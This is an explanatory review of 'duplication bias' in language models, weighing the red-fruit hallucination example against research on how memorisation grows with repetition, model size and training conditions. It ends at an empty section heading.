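# Duplication bias in language models: when memorised associations override what the user asked for

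## The red-fruit example and the argument behind it

Duplication bias is a proposed explanation for one kind of mistake that large language models make. These models write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. They learn to do this from an enormous body of existing writing, in which some passages appear many times. According to the proposal, a model memorises these passages so strongly that it recites them even when the user has ruled them out.

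The term "duplication bias" comes from the first version, posted in November 2023, of Huang, Yu and colleagues' *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). (Hallucination is the field's word for fluent output that is false or does not fit what the user supplied.) In one example from a table in the survey, a user asks for some red fruits, excluding apples, and the model lists red apples. The table gives the cause as a premise, that one sentence about red fruits is overwhelmingly repeated in the model's training data.

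Huang and colleagues assumed that premise. They did not count how often any such sentence occurs in a real corpus (a body of training text) or give a model the request. The example therefore shows what duplication bias would look like but is not evidence that it happens.

Huang and colleagues define duplication bias as a tendency of models to "overly prioritize the recall of duplicated data" and so drift from what the user wanted. The red-fruit answer may contain nothing false, since plenty of apples are red, but it counts as a hallucination because they use the word broadly. They separate factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with the world or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. Faithfulness hallucination includes ignoring an instruction. In one of their examples, a model is asked to translate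 "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. The red-fruit answer also ignores an instruction, in this case an explicit request to leave something out.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) uses the common rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

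A very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determines those probabilities. A model's size is its number of parameters, from a few billion in small models to hundreds of billions or more in large ones. An automatic procedure sets the parameters during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It works through the corpus, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes the procedure as maximum-likelihood estimation and compares it to autocomplete.

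A little arithmetic shows where repetition comes in. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a passage x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Pre-training tries to make this sum small:

−Σ k(x) · log p(x)

The sum runs over the distinct passages in the corpus, and the duplication count k(x) is the number of times passage x occurs. A passage that occurs 1,000 times therefore carries 1,000 times the weight of one that occurs once, and the model gains that much more from predicting it exactly.

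This is not enough to produce the red-fruit failure, because every probability in the sum depends on context. A perfect predictor would give the repeated sentence a high probability after the kind of text that preceded it in training, but could still give apples a probability near zero after a request that excludes them. The failure occurs only if the model applies what it learned in one context to another where it does not belong, and the duplication count alone does not guarantee that.

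Decoding is how the program picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and other settings restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. Brunello notes that models in production typically avoid greedy decoding because it can make the text repetitive.

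The choice of decoding method affects how often a forbidden item appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model about to name its first red fruit gives "apples" a probability of 60% and "cherries" 20% when the request contains no exclusion. Adding "excluding apples" lowers apples to 35% and raises cherries to 40%, so greedy decoding prints "cherries" and the model appears to obey. If the exclusion had raised cherries only to 30%, greedy decoding would have printed "apples", even though their probability had fallen just as much. Sampling can produce apples even when their probability is low. If apples keep a 5% chance at each place in a list of five fruits, and the draws are independent, the chance that they appear somewhere is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single list that includes apples therefore doesn't show whether the exclusion had no effect or almost enough.

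Pre-training by itself produces what Huang and colleagues call a completion machine. It continues text, and a natural continuation of a request may be another request. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Duplication bias, if it exists, is a case where tendencies from pre-training override this later training to do as the user asks.

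### Why training text contains so many repeats

Developers need far more text than anyone could select by hand. Brunello estimates that the training data of small open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 runs to roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia is about 6.3 billion tokens by the same estimate, or about 0.3% of the low end of that range. Most of the rest has to be scraped from the web, where people constantly copy things.

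Near-duplicates and long repeated strings are common in training corpora, according to *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024), which lists duplicates among the sources of hallucination. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that some repeats come from popular texts, because the same strings recur across books and scraped pages. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the same document may be in more than one of the collections that go into a corpus, or a website may plagiarise or reword a news story from elsewhere.

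*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* reports that duplication counts in large web datasets follow a power law, with a small proportion of the data repeated very many times and the counts falling off extremely quickly after that. A sentence as common as the one in the red-fruit premise would have to belong to that small group. Some sentence about fruit may belong to it, but the survey gives no reason to think so.

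Developers also try to remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication, which the first version of the survey recommends as the remedy for duplication bias. Huang and colleagues describe several methods. To find exact copies, software searches for identical strings, using an index called a suffix array to make the search practical on large datasets. To find near-copies, it looks for pairs of documents that share many short runs of words. A newer method, SemDeDup, compares numerical representations of meaning to catch passages that make the same point in different words. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a later survey, says that models may still memorise frequently occurring data despite these efforts.

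### The six premises

Huang and colleagues had no experiment on the whole claim. They built it from separate earlier findings about memorisation and repetition, and let the red-fruit example carry the last stretch. Laid out in full, and with one step that the survey leaves unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. Language models memorise some of their training text, and larger models memorise more of it.
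2. Models memorise repeated text more than text that occurs once.
3. Heavy repetition shifts a model from generalising to reciting.
4. Frequent associations, and not only copied sentences, have this effect.
5. Recalled content can beat an explicit instruction.
6. Requests to exclude something fail for this reason.

Premises 1 and 2 are the easiest to test because "memorised" can be defined exactly. A passage is memorised, or extractable, if the model reproduces it word for word when given the text that preceded it in training. Researchers can vary the size of the model or the number of times a passage is duplicated and measure how much more text they recover. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which the survey cites, concludes that duplicates bias a model towards particular kinds of examples.

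Premise 3 is that repetition damages or displaces a model's ability to generalise, which means applying learned patterns to inputs that the training data did not contain. Good recall does not by itself show this. A model might store the red-fruit sentence perfectly and still be able to write a new list that fits the request, just as a person can know a poem by heart and still write a letter. If repetition does not damage or displace the ability to generalise, the repeated sentence is only one possible continuation among many, and something else has to explain why the model produced it when the request called for a different one.

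The survey's account of duplication bias does not include premise 4. The red-fruit example doesn't need it, because the example assumes a sentence that the model can copy, but the argument needs it to apply outside the example. People seldom copy whole lists of red fruits. They write new ones, in different orders and with different fruits, but "apple" often appears near "red" and "fruit". This is co-occurrence, which means that two words or ideas appear in the same passages, whether or not anyone copied a passage. A model can learn an association from co-occurrence, that is, a tendency to produce one item when the text mentions the other. If real models do list the forbidden apples, an association seems a more likely cause than a stored sentence.

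The first version of the survey treats co-occurrence as a cause of hallucination separate from duplication. Its example is a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often appear together. Al-Mahmood (2025), in *LLM Hallucination*, summarises this part of the survey under the name "knowledge shortcuts", meaning that the model relies on words that frequently occur together instead of on the fact. The Toronto error shows how an association could produce a wrong answer to a plain question, but not that an association can override a condition the user has stated. Premise 4 has to establish this for premises 5 and 6 to apply to ordinary requests. The difference between co-occurrence and duplication also matters for the remedy, because even thorough deduplication would leave most of the thousands of unrelated pages that happen to mention red apples, which are not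 copies of one another.

Premise 5 moves the argument from what a model has stored to what it does with a request. The relevant failure is an override, in which the model breaks an explicit constraint by giving the answer it would have given without the constraint. A single exchange cannot establish this, so a tester has to run the request both with and without the exclusion. If the model lists apples first in both cases, an override is at least a reasonable description. If it mentions apples only when the user does, the failure is of another kind.

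Premise 6 is the most ambitious because it claims a cause. People could agree that models sometimes include what a user told them to leave out, yet disagree about why. The recalled list may have been too strong. The model may have handled the word "excluding" badly, and would have done so with an obscure fruit as well. Or mentioning apples may have made apples more probable. Each of these would produce the same bad list. The survey also leaves open whether recall explains most failed exclusions or only some. One convincing case is enough to show that it explains some, but showing that it explains most requires some idea of how often the other causes are responsible.

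### What became of the term

Huang and colleagues revised the survey in November 2024, removing duplication bias as a category in the text and the red-fruit row from the table. The table's caption still lists duplication bias, between imitative falsehoods and social biases. The revision gives no reason for the change, so it would be a mistake to infer a retraction or an editor's demand for a shorter paper.

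The revised text keeps much of the surrounding argument. It still states that neural networks tend to memorise training data and that the tendency grows with model size, which is premise 1, and it still covers deduplication, now under data filtering. The table also keeps an example that depends on repetition. The claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb appears many times in the training data, so the model repeats it. The survey calls this an imitative falsehood, meaning an error that the model copies from its sources. The Edison answer is wrong because the repeated claim is wrong, whereas the deleted row illustrated that repetition could do harm even when the repeated sentence was true, if the user had asked for something else.

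Later reviews still use the term, but not always in the same sense. Brunello defines duplication bias as generating sequences that exactly match a memorised chunk of training data. Al-Mahmood, citing the survey, describes it as outputs that favour over-memorised information over accurate content. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) extends the term further by tracing the bias to people's emphasis on some words or concepts in their writing, which includes premise 4 without arguing for it. All three rely on earlier work for the term rather than on a new test of the red-fruit claim.

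These differences matter for checking the claim. A model that lists apples in a freshly worded sentence shows no duplication bias in Brunello's sense, because it has copied nothing, but it might well show it in the sense of *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*. A model that recites a famous speech at a user's request meets Brunello's requirement of an exact match with the training data, even though it has done nothing wrong.

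## How memorisation grows with repetition and model size

Since 2022, repeated tests have confirmed premises 1 and 2, that memorisation grows with model size and with repetition. The amount memorised also depends heavily on factors that neither premise mentions.

### What counts as memorised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition of memorisation that much later work uses. A string s is extractable from a model with k tokens of context if s appears in the training data directly after some k-token string p, and the model produces exactly s when prompted with p under greedy decoding.

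In the paper's example, a corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789". Counting words instead of tokens for simplicity, the prompt p is "My phone number is" and its length k is 4. If the model's most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The same test would work on a sentence about fruit. Suppose the corpus contains "Popular red fruits include apples, cherries and strawberries", and a researcher gives the model the first four words. If the model continues "apples, cherries and strawberries", the rest of the sentence is extractable. If it continues "apples, strawberries and cherries", it fails the test, although either list would be equally wrong for a user who had asked for no apples.

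Papers use different terms for this property. In their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it discoverable memorisation. They use "extractable" for text that someone can draw out of a model without access to the training data, which is harder because that person can't look up a working prompt in the data and has to find one another way. They also report that greedy decoding misses some of what a model has stored, and that random sampling can nearly double the amount that leaks.

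### The GPT-Neo experiments

Carlini and colleagues ran their test on GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages, code and other text. The experiment was possible because the corpus is public, which let the researchers count how many copies of a passage it contained.

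To study repetition, Carlini and colleagues sorted passages into narrow bands by duplication count and took 1,000 from each. One band, for example, held passages that occur between 724 and 861 times. So few passages recur hundreds of times that a plain random sample of 50,000 would probably have missed them. They repeated the process for ten lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, and collected roughly 500,000 passages that occur between 2 and 900 times.

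The researchers gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words in this corpus) and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced them. One wrong token counted as a failure.

The share of passages that the models reproduced rose with model size in an almost perfect log-linear fit, with each tenfold increase in size adding 19 percentage points. A doubling therefore adds about 6 points, and the 48-fold step from the smallest model to the largest adds about 32. This growth must eventually slow because no model can reproduce more than 100% of the passages. The percentages themselves also mean little in isolation, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled the sample with repeated text.

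The models' reproduction rate also rose log-linearly with the number of copies. They rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and reproduced those with hundreds far more often. On such a trend, going from 8 copies to 80 raises the rate about as much as going from 80 to 800.

The third factor was the amount of context. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when given 450 tokens. Some memorised text appears only when the prompt contains enough of the original, which Carlini and colleagues call the discoverability phenomenon.

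Larger models are better at predicting text in general, so they might correctly complete passages they never saw in training. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, a family of similarly sized models that OpenAI trained on a different web corpus. If prediction alone explained the result, GPT-2 should have done about as well as GPT-Neo. Instead, it completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not show the same growth. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, runs of the same few tokens and common phrases. Most of the 40% therefore reflects memory of particular passages.

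Carlini and colleagues also drew a random sample to find out how much of a typical training corpus a model retains. Given all but the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token passages, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of them, the smallest 4% and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. They estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The Pile is 825 gigabytes, so 1% is a lot of text, but this test can't recover most passages.

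### Where repetition predicts less well

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other model families and found that larger models again memorised more, but the effect of duplication was less consistent. The T5 models, which range from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, learn by filling in words deleted from a passage. Larger T5 models memorised more than smaller ones, but the family memorised far less than GPT-Neo. Among sequences that occur 100 times, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorised 3.5%, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model memorised 53.6% with 150 tokens of context.

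In T5, an 11-billion-parameter model family, more copies did not always mean more memorisation. The model completed at least 6.2% of the sequences that appeared 138 to 158 times in its training data, but below 5.1% of those that appeared 159 to 196 times. The difference was too large to be chance. Carlini and colleagues read the sequences and found that the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

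Memorisation also grew with size in OPT, a family that Meta trained on a modified and deduplicated relative of the Pile. But the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model did, despite being more than 500 times larger. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation had prevented memorisation or whether a small change in the training mix had altered which passages the models memorised. Premise 1 is therefore safe only for comparisons within a family, where developers train different sizes of model on the same data.

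The shape of the duplication curve also depends on the test. Xiong and colleagues cite Kandpal and colleagues (2022), who found that doubling the number of copies of a passage in the training data more than doubled how often models reproduced it. Even so, the models produced repeated passages much less often than a system that drew examples directly from its training data would.

### Setting the number of copies by chance

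The blank-space result shows a wider difficulty in separating the effect of repetition from the effect of wording. The text that people copy most, such as software licences and legal notices, differs from text that they don't copy. A model may recite a licence because its training data contained thousands of copies or because the wording is predictable.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of repetition from the effect of how easy a passage is by setting the number of copies themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text and inserted extra material, including book passages, Wikipedia articles, made-up biographies and test questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 training documents that matched the inserted texts. Because the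 assignment was random, easy passages were no more likely than others to get 256 copies.

Repetition still increased memorisation, so predictable wording can't explain the whole effect. The larger model memorised more on every task at any duplication count, and it showed measurable memorisation with fewer copies. This is better evidence for premise 2 than a count of naturally occurring copies, and it supports premise 1 under nearly identical training conditions.

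Wei and colleagues then varied the amount of other text by training some models on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion, with the same texts inserted the same number of times. On nearly all tasks, memorisation rose more slowly with the duplication count in the larger corpus. A passage with 256 copies occurs about 2.6 times per billion tokens in the smaller corpus and about 0.5 times per billion in the larger. The red-fruit example assumes an "overwhelmingly" repeated sentence, so we need to know the sentence's rate as well as its count. A thousand copies might be enough for memorisation in a small corpus but have little effect in one with trillions of tokens.

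It also mattered when the copies appeared in training. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during certain parts of training. Models that received them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end. Models that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than models that received them throughout. Early and late copies count equally in the sum that pre-training is designed to minimise, so this effect must come from the way training proceeds. Xiong and colleagues describe one hypothesis, that adjustments for later text gradually overwrite the results of earlier ones.

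### Whether size adds most to heavily repeated text

If larger models memorised more mainly from heavily repeated passages, duplication bias could get worse as models grew, even with the same data. The GPT-Neo results give this some support. In the sample full of repeated text, the fitted line rises by about 32 points between the smallest model and the largest. In the random sample, the same two models differ by only 3 points (4% against 7%).

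The effect of model size differs less between the two samples when measured as a ratio. Going from 4% to 7% is a 1.75-fold increase, while the fitted line for the repeated sample implies a rise from roughly 21% to 53%, or about 2.5-fold. The comparison is rough because the two samples also differed in how much context the models received. It suggests that increasing model size adds many more memorised passages where repetition is common, but that the proportional increase is only moderately larger.

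Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, broke down GPT-Neo's results by model size and duplication count. He sampled 1,000 sequences, each 150 tokens long, from three bands: fewer than 10 copies, 10 to 99, and 100 to 999. He also examined whether complex text is harder to memorise, using intrinsic dimension to measure complexity.

A separate language model turns each token of a passage into a point in a high-dimensional space. The passage's intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions those points spread along. A passage from a website's privacy policy scored 2.08, while a description of a lakeside town scored 9.07.

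When passages had few copies, models of every size memorised simple ones more readily than complex ones. In the middle band of copy counts, large models still memorised simple passages more readily, but by a smaller margin, while small models memorised complex passages slightly more. Above 100 copies, memorisation levelled off and the difference almost disappeared. Arnold concluded that at this point the number of copies and the size of the model mattered far more than what the text was like.

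These results fit a simple explanation, that a model needs a certain number of copies to memorise a passage and larger models need fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model needs around 100 copies and a large one around 30. Neither memorises a passage with 2 copies, and both memorise one with 1,000. They differ in the middle of the range, where only the large model memorises a passage with 60 copies.

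*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on book excerpts with 1 to 128 copies each in the training data, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an excerpt. The paper extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorise a sequence after only two or three exposures if its developers took no steps to prevent it. This estimate extends a trend from only three models to one nearly nine times the size of the largest.

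*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorised passages by type and compares models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One type made up 4.49% of the passages memorised by the smallest model and 11.34% of those memorised by the largest. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models memorise more rare sequences that they couldn't rebuild from a pattern.

Greater size therefore helps a model memorise text with fewer copies as well as the most repeated text. As a result, a larger model has more memorised sentences that might intrude on an answer. However, a fairly small model might already have memorised a sentence repeated as heavily as the one in the red-fruit example almost as strongly as possible, in which case making the model larger would do little to strengthen the association.

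### Why larger models need fewer copies

A model with more parameters can store more, but that doesn't obviously explain why it needs fewer repetitions to store any one passage. Xiong and colleagues list the question of what makes larger models memorise more among the open problems. One possibility is that larger models have already learned more about language, so they have less left to learn about each new sentence.

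Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits instead of text. Because the digits were random, a model could predict the next one reliably only by remembering the sequence. They ranked the sequences and showed each one with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the first appeared 100 times as often as the hundredth. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly, which is less strict than requiring a verbatim match.

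Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models also needed fewer presentations of a sequence to memorise it, even though the sequences had no grammar or meaning to exploit. This supports what the GPT-2 comparison suggested, that the advantage of size cannot come entirely from predicting language better.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the speed of memorisation to what they call meta-memorisation, in which memorising many sequences makes a model faster at memorising new ones. To test this, they replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, as expected, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after training on them once.

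They also worked out how fast the rate of memorisation grows. Let n be the number of presentations that a sequence of rank k needs. They found that n falls as k rises, roughly as k^(−α), because the model reaches rarer sequences later in training, when it has become more efficient. If the rate of memorisation grows with training time t as t^β, the two exponents are linked:

β = α / (1 − α)

A sequence of rank k appears with a probability proportional to 1/k. If the model memorises it after n appearances, the training time needed is proportional to n divided by that probability, which grows as k^(1 − α). The total amount the model can memorise by time t grows as t^(β + 1), and the sequence receives a share of it proportional to 1/k. Every sequence has 100 digits, so the amount received by the time a sequence is memorised must be the same for every rank, which requires (1 − α)(β + 1) = 1. The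 measured α was about 0.7 for twelve-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models, which puts β between about 2 and 6.

The number of copies needed to memorise a passage therefore depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed. Random digits are very different from a web corpus, though, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the effect grows or shrinks when a model has to learn the patterns of language at the same time.

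### Newer models and the kinds of text they memorise

GPT-Neo is now old, and its training corpus was small by current standards. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (March 2026), Chen, Han and Miyao compared six model families with public training data: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

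The share of memorised sequences again rose almost log-linearly with model size within each family, but it differed by a factor of up to 100 between families. StarCoder, which was trained on computer code, reached nearly 10%, while the first generation of OLMo had the lowest rates. The third generation of OLMo memorised a smaller share than the second at the same sizes, although it is more capable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its larger training corpus, which is consistent with the dilution that Wei and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues add that the larger corpus may still increase the absolute number of memorised sequences when the share falls.

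They also measured how common the individual tokens in a sequence are, which is different from how often the whole sequence is duplicated. Memorised sequences tended to contain more common tokens, though there were exceptions in both directions, including sequences of common tokens that the models had not memorised. This result bears on premise 2 only indirectly, because a sentence made entirely of common words can still occur only once.

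The type of text matters more for the red-fruit example. Free text, meaning ordinary prose, made up a larger share of memorised sequences in larger models. It rose from 5.5% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter one, and from 21.9% in the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to 28.1% in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 74.3% of memorised sequences came from highly structured sources, such as code and mathematical expressions. A memorised sentence about fruit is thus more likely in a larger model, but it would not be typical of what these models memorise.

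### Redundancy within a passage

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that how easily a passage is memorised depends on its redundancy as well as its number of copies. Redundancy here means how much of the text could be recovered if part of it were missing. They tested Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences from the Pile, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the original, and counted scores above 0.5 as memorised.

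Zhang and colleagues then looked at memorised and non-memorised sequences separately. In the 12-billion-parameter model, as repetition rose from 0 to 60, the average score of the memorised group rose only from 0.95 to 0.99. The average for the non-memorised group held steady up to 18 repetitions and then fell from 0.18 to 0. They conclude that repetition is a surface feature and that a deeper factor must explain memorisation. They also report that about 79% of memorised sequences have low redundancy.

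The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because separating sequences by outcome hides the effect that premise 2 predicts. For example, if repetition raises a sequence's score from 0.3 to 0.9, the sequence moves from the non-memorised group to the memorised one, so neither group's average properly shows the improvement.

The direction of the redundancy result is also in some doubt. According to the abstract, more redundant content is more memorable, which contradicts the 79% figure. Zhang and colleagues base their measure on entropy, which is high when a text's tokens are varied and low when they repeat. Their printed formula can only give values between 1 and 2, but they report averages from 4.15 to 4.45. Those averages look more like plain entropy, which can't exceed 5 bits for a 32-token opening. If they are plain entropy, a low score means repetitive text, and the finding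 is the reverse of the one they state.

This reversed reading would fit the other evidence better. Arnold found that simple passages were easier to memorise when copies were few, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that the rare passages their largest model had memorised tended to be easy to complete. The objection is still right that a passage's content matters, but Arnold's results suggest that it matters least above 100 copies, which is where the red-fruit example would have to be.

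### The missing opening

In almost all of these experiments, researchers prompted the model with the words that came just before the target text in training. A user who writes "Name some red fruits, excluding apples" doesn't supply those words, though the request may have the same subject as a memorised sentence.

Models recall memorised text much more reliably when the prompt supplies more of it. Wei and colleagues tested this with the made-up biographies. One says that Dora Sloan is from the United States and was born in Phoenix, then gives her university, birthday and other details. When the prompt supplied most of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus recovered missing details with close to 100% accuracy after just 16 copies. When the prompt gave only the name, accuracy fell considerably. The model had stored the details, but a short prompt often failed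 to retrieve them.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) examines which part of the context leads a model to recall memorised text. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program moves a section from inside a document to the end, so that the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. The experiment trained one 3-billion-parameter model this way and another in the usual left-to-right order. Both were trained on 4,096-token excerpts from old books, each shown between 1 and 128 times.

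Both models first received 100 tokens from random places in the excerpts. A passage counted as extractable if the model gave the exact next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1%. Even by this generous standard, the left-to-right model had memorised only 3,279 of roughly 337,000 passages, about 1%, and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230. A passage in a heavily repeated document was therefore not necessarily easy to recover, even when the prompt contained the 100 tokens before it. Recall was much better when the prompt came from the very beginning of an excerpt.

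*Positional Fragility in LLMs* also finds that the beginning is especially important for recall. Its 1- and 3-billion-parameter models recalled excerpts best from short openings of around 50 tokens, although the 8-billion-parameter model did equally well with longer ones. Carlini and colleagues found that more context helps, but in small models the position of the context can matter more than its length.

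Von Arx and Dieudonné then tested their fill-in-the-middle model with context on both sides of the gap. When they replaced the text before the gap with an unrelated passage from another book, recall almost disappeared, even though the correct text still followed the gap. Replacing the text after the gap reduced recall much less. A user's request resembles the first case in that the words before the answer differ from those in training, but a request about red fruits, unlike the unrelated passage, is at least on the right subject.

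Deployed models also hold a good deal of memorised text that they don't reproduce in response to ordinary questions. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, rarely recites memorised code in normal use and does so mostly when the prompt already contains a long stretch of very similar code. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that makes chat models abandon their usual behaviour and produce up to 150 times more verbatim training text than they do in response to typical user queries.

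The model can supply the opening of the memorised sentence itself if it begins its reply with "Popular red fruits include". The opening might not need to be long, since Chen and colleagues found that less than half of the original 32 tokens was often enough to trigger a memorised sequence in Pythia and StarCoder. But the exclusion would still be in the context, and these experiments did not test whether a recitation that starts this way would continue despite it.

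A model can also use a fact from its training data without reciting the text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events and then asked them questions about those events. They found that the conditions that favour verbatim recall may not be the ones that help a model answer questions. Training on compact lists of the facts improved the answers least, while training on more varied documents, such as news stories and blog posts about the same events, improved them more.

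Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced exact copies of the biographies with paraphrases. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered name-only prompts more accurately than the one trained on identical copies. Most web text about red apples also varies in wording.

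## Whether repetition makes models recite instead of generalise

Experiments support a limited version of premise 3, the claim that heavy repetition shifts a model from generalising to reciting. Repeating a small share of the training data can make a model worse at predicting text outside its training data, but this effect is largest at a moderate number of copies and usually shrinks at very high counts like those in the red-fruit example.

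### Measuring generalisation and recitation

Researchers usually measure generalisation by a model's loss on text held out of the training data. The loss, in nats, is the average of −ln p over the tokens of that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.0), or about 13.5%, for the correct token, and a loss of 2.2 nats to about 11%.

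Copying from the prompt is a narrower test. If a prompt contains an unusual name several times and then its first syllable, a model can complete the name by copying it from earlier in the prompt. Researchers count this as generalisation because the same procedure works on any content.

For recitation, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count the bits that a model has stored about a particular passage. A passage to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a better prediction means a shorter code. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

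memorised bits = −log₂ p(reference) − (−log₂ p(best))

Here p(best) is the higher of the two models' probabilities for the passage. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, it has memorised nothing, even if it completes the passage correctly. This allows for cases such as a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model might calculate without having stored it.

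### The 2022 experiment

For premise 3, the survey relied on *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and 10% from a small pool of text that it saw repeatedly. They varied the size of the pool but kept its share at 10%, so the pool might be, for example, 1% of the total repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

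Hernandez and colleagues expressed the damage as a reduction in effective model size. Loss changes smoothly with size in models trained without repeats, so they could estimate how large such a model would need to be to match the loss of a damaged one. When 0.1% of the data occurred 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did little better than a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats. The repeated text made up 10% of the training data, and leaving it out would have done much less harm.

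A few repeats or very many did little damage, but performance was worst in between, at about the point where the model had almost memorised the repeated data. That point depended on the size of the model. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the damage was greatest at around 1 billion parameters.

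Some rough arithmetic in the paper suggests why training would produce a worse model. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10% and, as a result, predicts the other 90% only as well as the smaller one. Its average loss on the training data is then

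0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the change even though the model gets worse at everything it has not memorised. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that this happens only in the middle of the range. If 5% of the data occurs twice, the model sees it too rarely to memorise it and may also lack the capacity. If 0.01% occurs 1,000 times, the model memorises it easily, but doing so uses little of its capacity.

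Repeated training data harmed copying more than prediction in general. Hernandez and colleagues put the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel into a prompt 11 times and measured how well models predicted it. With only 3% of the training tokens repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, the models' effective size fell by a factor of 3 on this test, compared with at most 1.15 on ordinary unseen text. In the last three appearances of "Potters", a very small, single-layer model trained without repeated data gave the word's ending a probability above 97%, while the version trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%.

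The researchers connected this to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. At the same 3% share, the models scored only as well at locating the earlier occurrence as models about 1.5 times smaller. This extra damage appeared when the repeated share was low but not across the whole range, so the evidence for the link to induction heads is weaker than the evidence for the copying result.

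Hernandez and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism for a shift from generalising to memorising, wording that is close to premise 3. They showed that the models got worse at prediction and copying as they memorised the pool. They did not check whether the models produced memorised passages where other text belonged, which is what "reciting" has to mean in the red-fruit example.

### Repetition measured in wasted computation

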